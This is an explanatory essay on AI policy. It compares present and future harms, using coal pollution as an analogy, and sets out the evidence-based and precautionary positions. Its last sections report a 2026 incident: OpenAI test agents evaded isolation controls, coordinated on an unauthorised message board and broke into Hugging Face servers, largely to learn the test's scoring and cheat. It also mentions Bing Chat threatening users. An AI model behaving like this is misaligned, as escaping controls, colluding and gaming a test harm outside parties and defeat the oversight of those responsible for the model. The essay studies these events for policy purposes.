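# Governing the present and future harms of a technology at the same time

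## What it means for a technology to have present and future harms

A coal-fired power plant releases fine particles, which harm the people downwind within days, and carbon dioxide, which warms the climate for centuries. Many technologies do harm now and threaten different or greater harm later, and the governments that regulate them have often known about both. They have to decide which harm to address first, or whether one set of rules can address both. Since 2023, people have regularly debated this choice for artificial intelligence (AI), disagreeing about how much weight to give the harm that existing systems do and how much to give the possible dangers of far more capable ones.

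The coal plant's damage to its neighbours is now fairly well measured. In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) combined the death records of Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance for people of 65 and over, with a model of how the wind carried pollution from 480 generating units. They attributed 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from these units, falling from more than 43,000 a year up to 2007 to 1,600 in 2020. Most of these particles form in the air from sulphur dioxide, a gas that burning coal gives off. Deaths fell quickly where operators cut this pollution. Those attributed to the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania averaged 640 a year before 2008 and 80 a year after the plant installed scrubbers, which strip sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, in 2009 and 2010.

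These estimates depend on the method used. For 2006, the main analysis gives 35,000 deaths, while a more detailed model of air chemistry gives 20,000. The direction of the effect is much less uncertain. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults*, a study of American plant closures, used a different design, comparing the change in mortality among older adults in places that lost a coal plant with the change in places that did not. Mortality fell by about 3.6% where a plant had closed.

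Carbon dioxide from the same chimneys stays in the air much longer. According to Shindell (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide’s Residence Time in the Atmosphere*, vegetation, soils and the ocean typically take up half of a given year's emissions in about 30 years, and the remainder takes far longer. According to *What Would Happen to Future Climate if We Stopped Emissions Today?*, part of the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, 15 to 40% of a very large pulse of carbon dioxide would still be in the air after a thousand years. So some of the carbon dioxide Keystone emitted in 2007 will be warming the planet long after everyone who breathed its particles has died.

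A present harm is damage that a technology is already doing to people whom an investigator could in principle identify. A future harm is damage that people expect or fear from a technology but that has not yet occurred on the scale in question. The first definition includes "in principle" because the victims may be particular people whom nobody can identify in practice. Henneman and colleagues can estimate roughly how many people the Keystone plant killed in an average year (640) and where, but they cannot tell which people they were, and no death certificate lists the plant as a cause. The second definition includes "on the scale in question" because some of the expected damage may already be happening. Climate change already does damage, so carbon dioxide has a present harm, and the larger warming that continued emissions would bring is a future one.

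Neither definition depends on how certain the harm is. A future harm may be close to certain, like further warming if emissions continue, or it may be speculative.

### Flow and stock pollutants

Economists call sulphur dioxide a flow pollutant because it clears quickly, so its damage falls soon after emissions fall. It lasts one to four days in the atmosphere, according to Lieb (2004), *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution*. Carbon dioxide is called a stock pollutant because it accumulates, so its damage can keep growing after emissions fall.

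A pollutant can keep accumulating even after a large cut in emissions. Suppose its stock is 100 units, and every year factories add 4 units and natural processes remove 1, so the stock grows by 3 a year. If a government halves emissions to 2 units, which would be a drastic policy in most industries, the stock still grows by 1 a year. After ten years it reaches 110 units, instead of the 130 it would have reached without the cut. To hold the stock at 100, the government must cut emissions by three quarters, to 1 unit, and the stock shrinks only if emissions fall below that.

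A flow pollutant stays in the air for only a few days, so the same halving of emissions halves its concentration almost immediately, as most people would expect.

The calculation is crude in one respect, since it fixes natural removal at 1 unit however large the stock becomes. Lieb's economic model has nature remove a constant share of the stock instead. If that share is 1% a year, then

stock next year = 0.99 × stock this year + emissions

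and the stock stops growing only when 1% of it equals a year's emissions. With emissions of 2 units that happens at 200, and with emissions of 4 at 400. Halving emissions does halve the level at which the stock eventually settles. But that level is still twice today's, and the stock takes about 70 years to get halfway there.

Carbon dioxide fits neither version exactly, because several natural processes remove it at different speeds. The IPCC offers a useful rule for policy, which is that long-term temperature depends largely on the total quantity people have emitted and hardly at all on when they emitted it. A tonne emitted early therefore means deeper cuts later to stay under a given temperature. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether, the temperature would stay roughly constant for many centuries rather than fall, and sea level and ice sheets would go on adjusting for much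 longer.

The Shenango Coke Works in Pittsburgh, which baked coal into fuel for steelmaking, caused one harm that eased after it closed in January 2016 and another that persisted. *Health and economic benefits of energy, urban planning, and food interventions*, a review of such cases, reports 6,744 fewer local emergency visits for heart and circulatory trouble over the next three years. The closure also ended about 1.3 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. That kept the plant from adding more of the gas but brought no comparable relief, because much of what it had emitted in earlier years was still in the air.

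The line between flow and stock pollutants is not sharp. Lieb points out that even sulphur dioxide is strictly speaking a stock, with a very short life. Methane lasts about ten years, so a minister with four years in office might reasonably see it as a stock, while someone modelling the climate of 2300 would treat it as a flow. A later IPCC assessment (*What are short-lived climate forcers and how do they affect the climate?*) lists methane among the substances whose effect on the climate changes rapidly when emissions change. Even when a flow pollutant clears quickly from the air, the deaths it has already caused are permanent.

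### "Near-term" and "long-term" in the AI debate

People who work on AI policy have usually debated present and future harms as "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Typical near-term issues are data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, while typical long-term issues concern AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used these labels to make several distinctions besides the one about time, sometimes within a single definition. They cite a 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defined near-term issues by date (society faces them now) and long-term issues by technology (they arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced).

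Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish concerns about AI along four dimensions: capabilities (whether the concern is with today's systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (how soon the effects fall on society), certainty (how well anyone understands the effects), and extremity (how large the effects might be). All four are matters of degree. Effects five or ten years away are neither immediate nor remote, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that a two-way split had led researchers to neglect such effects.

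Capabilities and impacts both concern time, though one can be near and the other distant. Certainty and extremity help to explain why a researcher picks one problem over another. Anyone who wants to work on the largest possible effects must usually accept more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the split between the two camps. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom they quote, once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His reason was that nobody could do productive work on a problem so far outside experience. A person could agree that advanced AI is far off and still reject that reason.

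The confusion has affected real debates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now, which a survey about arrival dates could not settle.

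Even ordinary software can be near-term on some of the four dimensions and long-term on others. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a program that turns down people from poor districts more often than their repayment records warrant. The refusals happen today, and an auditor with access to the files could count them. But a family that cannot borrow to buy a house has less to leave to its children, so part of the effect arrives a generation later, when it is much harder to trace back to the program. Each refusal is a small harm, but the total across a country over decades might be very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone have this kind of case in mind when they ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality.

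By the definitions above, the refusals are a present harm, and the wider wealth gap a generation later is a future one. The same program produces both, much as one chimney emits both sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide. The gap also behaves somewhat like a stock, in that it would probably keep widening, though more slowly, if the bank halved its unfair refusals.

Two people could agree on all four dimensions and still set different priorities, because one of them thinks society owes more to people alive today, or to the worst off, than to people who may live later. They may also disagree about facts. For example, someone who expects very rapid progress in AI over the next few years has a reason to hurry that someone who expects slow progress does not.

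### The extinction statement of 2023

For some years this was mostly a dispute among researchers. It reached a much larger public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, though no leader of Meta did.

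The one-sentence AI extinction statement proposed no law, agency or test. Its organisers explained in a preamble that they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they also wrote that the damage AI was already doing around the world had to be addressed, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But the signatories endorsed only the sentence, which does not mention present harms.

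Critics, including the editors of *Nature*, objected that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from existing harms. The objection predated the statement. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the researcher Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The distraction hypothesis is the general claim that concern about future catastrophe from AI takes attention away from its present harms. Evidence can count for or against this claim, because it is about how journalists, legislators and funders spend their time. A different complaint, that the feared catastrophe is too speculative to act on, could be right even if nobody had been distracted. Some people worried about advanced AI had been just as dismissive of present harms, holding that the dangers of advanced AI are far greater than any present problem.

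Three positions on what governments should do underlie these exchanges. Some people say governments should deal first with harms that can already be shown, because the victims exist and the evidence can guide a remedy. Others say governments should act on some future harms before anyone can observe them, because by the time such a harm is obvious it may be too late to prevent most of it. A third group doubts that governments need to choose so often, and argues that many of the same rules can govern both kinds of harm.

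## The case for acting on harms that can already be shown

People who want governments to start with demonstrated harms agree that a government should have evidence of damage before it restricts anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that American regulators have tended to work this way, while the European Union leans more towards precaution. Supporters of this approach favour different policies. Some want new rules now for biased decisions, surveillance, fabricated intimate images and lost work, because they think these harms have already been shown. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, mainly oppose limits on who may build and release AI models, at least until someone can show how much risk the models add.

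### Harms with victims

In June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and called instead for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes these lines to attack them. The editors also wanted governments to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from the communities most exposed to them, to consultations such as the AI summit Britain was planning. This demand appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), another hostile response.

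Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained in May that experts had been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

The fullest list of those risks comes from *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an article by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *Scientific American* published it in 2023 and again in print in early 2024. Hanna and Bender name wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, defamation, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Much of their case concerns work. They write that software that manages staff enables wage theft, and that employers lay people off from stable jobs and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the machines' output. Contractors also label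 disturbing material so that chatbots will not repeat it, which is repetitive, often traumatic and poorly paid work.

A government can check whether a remedy helps people who are already being harmed. If a regulator orders a bank to change its loan-scoring program, an auditor can compare refusals in poor districts before and after the change. Henneman and colleagues made a similar comparison of deaths from the Keystone plant, but nobody can make one for a rule meant to prevent extinction.

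Acting on a present harm can also be urgent when the harm accumulates, as carbon dioxide does. Hanna and Bender's account of machine-written text fits this pattern. They call it a pollutant of the information people rely on and argue that the longer the "spill" goes on, the harder it becomes to find trustworthy sources, or to trust them once found.

### The companies' interest in talk of catastrophe

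Hanna and Bender also think that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments. Hanna and Bender call these commitments "toothless" and say that they hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and it directs regulators towards a danger for which nobody can yet hold the company responsible.

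*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published a day after the extinction statement, proposes a test of whether the industry leaders who signed it were sincere. It argues that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to national governments, which they did not do. But a signatory could sincerely fear extinction and still keep working, either because they expected the danger to come from a system several generations away or because they thought stopping alone would only hand the work to a rival.

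Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention from environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). An incident in July was harder to dismiss as marketing. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", and many observers took the phrase as an attempt to blame the AI for decisions made by OpenAI's executives and engineers, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that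 commentators had accepted the industry's account of its agents' power, though they would accept such an account from almost no other industry.

The argument from self-interest is a good reason to want outside evidence for what companies claim, but a much weaker reason to think the claims are false. Price and Connelly point out that many of the scientists worried about extinction work in universities, and that a company that cared only about sales would often do better to call its product harmless. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether the warnings have drawn attention away from present harms.

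### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the quality of the evidence, not on anyone's motives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how well people will govern it, so forecasters are left with personal judgement.

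Those judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

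Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions reveals little about whether she exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the exaggeration barely worsens her score. They calculate that the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

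The numbers are this large partly because the test mixes rare events with many ordinary ones. If the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million, she would expect about ten to happen. Almost certainly none would, and any judge would notice the error. But Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection still holds, because skill at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting an AI takeover.

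These estimates matter because officials might base policy on them. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% chance is an expected loss of 800,000. The first figure could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. They accept that forecasters may underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it, but they find the arguments for underestimation less persuasive and do not require opponents of restrictions to justify their estimates in the same way.

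### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, governments should choose measures that help across a wide range of possibilities. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means trying to limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

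Phishing illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A thief's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a marketer's, so a developer who tried to block the thief would block the marketer too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training catch the fraud later, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, they would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

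People who favor acting on harms that can already be shown doubt that nonproliferation could work for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost keeps falling. A country that relied on keeping models scarce would be badly exposed if one leaked. And with few companies supplying everyone, a single flaw in a model could affect every product built on it.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that an intervention needs an unusually strong justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, places the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the government's normal procedures. The more of these conditions apply, the stronger the justification must be. The paper does not rule out precaution. Its cautionary example is encryption, which the American government once tried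 to restrict because criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Resilience still depends on information about what is going wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to produce it. Existing records of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they miss whatever journalists miss. Duties to report failures, transparency rules for developers and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers would all help. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a *Science* article that Narayanan co-wrote, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. They want officials to treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to find out more. They also hope governments can help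 build a scientific consensus, though they admit this will be hard (Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*). Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic in their own essay, where they expect the two camps' worldviews to stay apart whatever the data show.

Stephen Casper and colleagues have warned that an official could demand evidence simply to delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues' version of the demand gives officials less of an excuse to delay, because it requires them to gather the evidence.

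### Where the two groups part

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, then entrenched bias, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, reads their argument as no objection to laws aimed at deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. A legislator could therefore support much of what Hanna and Bender want and still oppose licensing AI models.

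The disagreement begins with how such laws should work. One way to address biased decisions is to declare whole fields, such as hiring or insurance, "high-risk" and impose duties on any AI used there. Narayanan and Kapoor think this may be a mistake, because the same category could cover both software that rejects an applicant and software that only turns a scanned form into text. They want regulation to help useful AI spread, whereas Hanna and Bender think much less of it is worth spreading. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Hanna and Bender fault both the technology's enthusiasts and those who predict disaster for expecting too much from it, as Wink (2026) describes in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”*.

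Their *Scientific American* article compares chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison now looks wrong, because a system that gave random answers could not have broken into another company's computers. But people have still been wrongly arrested or underpaid, and the case for protecting them does not depend on the comparison.

A government can also decline to regulate for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The Trump administration has made "enhancing America's dominance in AI" its priority, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and officials with that aim could oppose rules on biased hiring software as readily as licences for advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and in 2025 they saw no sign of countries racing to adopt AI carelessly.

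### If the evidence comes too late

One objection is that nobody can collect evidence of extinction in time to use it. Price and Connelly's general rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test the hearts of many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem is much worse than an unnecessary test. Price and Connelly thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the risk from AI as confidently as this rule requires.

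Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the problem at the start of their essay on probabilities. They reply that people can build resilience before the harm occurs. A hospital can strengthen its computers before an attack, and a laboratory supplier can screen its customers now. They also expect early warnings. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Writers closer to Hanna and Bender add that work on present problems can also reduce later dangers. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* gives the example of AI in nuclear weapons systems, where a flawed and rather stupid program may be more likely to cause a disaster than a superintelligent one.

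The reply is strongest for measures that have few downsides if the feared catastrophe never comes, and weaker for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them, cautiously, because this spreads power and helps defenders, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend being ready to change course, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

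A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on probabilities asked how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They give reasons, such as the danger of relying on a few companies, but their numbers are no better than their opponents'. Their rule about the burden of proof determines which side should prevail when the risk is unknown, but it does not reduce the risk.

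Resilience also depends on government action, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor described the American record as underwhelming. Building resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to improve their defences, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

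After the summer's incidents, they argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. But they reject the view, common among security specialists, that companies need only apply 30-year-old techniques, because more capable agents will require better controls than anyone now has. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. Both measures apply to developers, whereas in 2025 they had mostly approved of regulators concentrating on how people use AI. The break-in also bears on their reply about early warnings, because it gave one and fell well short of a catastrophe. However, the agents were still being tested when they reached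 another company's systems.

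## The case for acting before a future harm can be observed

People who want governments to act on some harms before anyone can observe them usually make four claims: the harm could be extreme, it could be hard to reverse, safeguards take a long time to build, and clear evidence may arrive too late to use. They need these claims together, because people would have time to learn from experience if an extreme harm were slow and reversible, and a government could wait for proof if it could build a safeguard in a week.

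All four claims hold fairly well for carbon dioxide. Large warming would do enormous damage, the gas stays in the air for centuries, countries need decades to replace their power stations, and by the time everyone can see the warming, the gas that caused it is already in the air. For AI, each claim is open to dispute. Extinction would be extreme and irreversible, but people disagree about whether AI could cause it.

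The claims about time depend on how slowly governments move compared with AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one of the company's models could manage tasks of about an hour and a half, and a model released a year later could manage 12-hour tasks. If that pace continued, a law that took two years to pass would come into force when models could handle tasks 64 times as long as when drafting began. Task length is only a rough measure of ability, though, and a poor guide to how much damage a model could do.

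### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a precaution costs c, whether a government takes it now or later. Without the precaution, a harm of size H will occur with probability p. A government that acts now pays c and prevents the whole harm. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real, it pays c once the harm is clearly visible, but by then it can prevent only a share f of the damage. This is the preventable share. So

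expected cost of waiting = p × [c + H(1 − f)]

and acting now is cheaper when c is less than that, which simplifies to

c(1 − p) < pH(1 − f)

A government deciding whether to act early has to compare the money it can expect to waste on a false alarm with the damage it can expect to be unable to prevent if it acts late.

Suppose a policy would fully prevent a harm if adopted now, and the harm would cost 100 times as much as the policy. A government could instead wait and adopt the policy, at the same cost, only if the harm appears. If the harm has a 10% chance of appearing, the government should act now unless it could still prevent more than 91% of the harm later. If the chance is 1%, waiting has the lower expected cost as long as the government could still prevent more than 1% of the harm.

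The extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on both sides of that second figure. At the median AI expert's 3%, waiting is better if f exceeds about 68%, while at the median superforecaster's 0.38%, waiting is better whatever f is. But if H is 1,000 instead of 100, acting now is better even at 0.38%, unless f exceeds about 74%.

The calculation assumes that early action prevents all of the harm, that acting costs the same at either date, and that a government acts as soon as it sees the harm. It also leaves out the discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less with each year it is delayed, and treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss with the same average.

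For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that early action prevents all of the harm, because people would design the precaution before they understood the danger. If early action prevents only a share e of the harm, acting now is cheaper when c(1 − p) < pH(e − f). With p at 10% and e at 50%, waiting is cheaper once f exceeds 41%, compared with 91% if early action prevents all of the harm.

If two people roughly agree on the cost of a precaution and the size of the harm, their dispute is about p and f. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can know p, and they expect f to be high because small incidents should come before large ones. Those who want earlier action think p is high enough to matter and fear that f is low, because a very capable AI system might do most of its damage before anyone understood what was happening.

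### Price's reply to *Nature*

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) returns to the *Nature* editorial that he and Connelly had attacked the year before. He applies their rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He concludes that people need extreme confidence to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, but much less evidence to take it seriously. He does not claim that extinction is likely. He also thinks an influential journal has a particular duty to get this right while no institution exists to assess such risks.

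Price's comparison with criminal law helps explain why he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who should bear the burden of proof. Courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. Narayanan and Kapoor fear needless restrictions, so they place the burden on whoever wants them, while Price has extinction in mind and places it on whoever dismisses the warning. A government could partly satisfy both demands by taking the risk seriously enough to fund research without requiring licenses for AI models.

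Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure is for a single flight and the superforecasters' figure is for the rest of the century, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of that size.

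Price also answers the complaint that nobody can calculate these probabilities. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned the day before that the seals could fail in the cold. Their managers first agreed to recommend a delay, then overruled them when NASA officials objected. NASA's management had said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had run large trials that could settle how high the risk was, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

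Price is right that officials often have to use rough estimates, since doing nothing is also a choice. But the Thiokol engineers had designed the part that failed, and he acknowledges that their expertise was unusually clear-cut. The AI researchers who fear extinction have built today's systems, but the system they fear does not exist yet.

The argument also faces a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability matters whenever the feared disaster is large enough, anyone could block any technology by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this objection is reasonable, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those estimates, so his reply won't persuade them.

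### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asks why governments lack evidence, and argues that the existing evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and harms that have happened before. For example, a developer can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different ways, which is much harder to test for.

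Casper and colleagues also use *Challenger* as an example of the bias towards precedent. The shuttle had launched successfully nine times before the disaster, but those launches were weak evidence of safety. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per launch, as the engineers thought, the shuttle still had a 91% chance of surviving nine launches.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened the people using it. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could learn little from the episode.

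This skew affects present harms too. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". An official who demanded very strong proof could therefore refuse to regulate biased hiring software as well as advanced models.

Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. For AI, a ban on certain uses of a model would be substantive, while duties to register large models, let outsiders assess them and report serious incidents would be process regulation. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone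 a ban, but Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because the reports supply the missing evidence.

They list 15 measures of this sort. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute for studying AI. Most of the measures require developers to write things down. Companies otherwise have good reason not to, because, as lawyers warn engineers, an email about a dangerous design may later help someone sue the company.

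The waiting calculation shows why such rules can be worth having even when p is fairly low. Suppose p is 3% and f is 50%, with c and H still at 1 and 100. Restricting AI now costs 1, and waiting costs 1.53. Now suppose a reporting duty costs 0.1 and raises f to 80%, because officials notice trouble earlier and act on the reports. Waiting with the reports then costs 0.73, which is less than either. These numbers are invented, but they show that better evidence can strengthen the case for postponing restrictions, so someone who dislikes restrictions has a reason to support reporting duties that officials will act on.

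### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides some evidence about both p and f. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task, was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around these controls. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

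According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

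The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cooperate to do damage that nobody ordered, which until then had mostly been a prediction. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test, they sometimes got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, thinks the agent simply cheated at its task and had not "gone rogue".

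Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the company could have prevented the incident. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says it neglected very basic engineering practices. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that official investigators will focus on the agents and overlook the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

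OpenAI's follow-up test partly supports Khlaaf. In the test, running the model with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Outsiders have not confirmed this, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well safeguards worked. Even if carelessness explains the whole incident, a careless company could also cause a much larger one.

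The evidence about f is mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but OpenAI had already received smaller ones. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The security team rebuilt it, the tests resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The people handling the crash had not understood what the earlier behaviour meant, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it estimates would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running on these tests.

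People may therefore prevent a much smaller share of a harm than f, the share they could prevent. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

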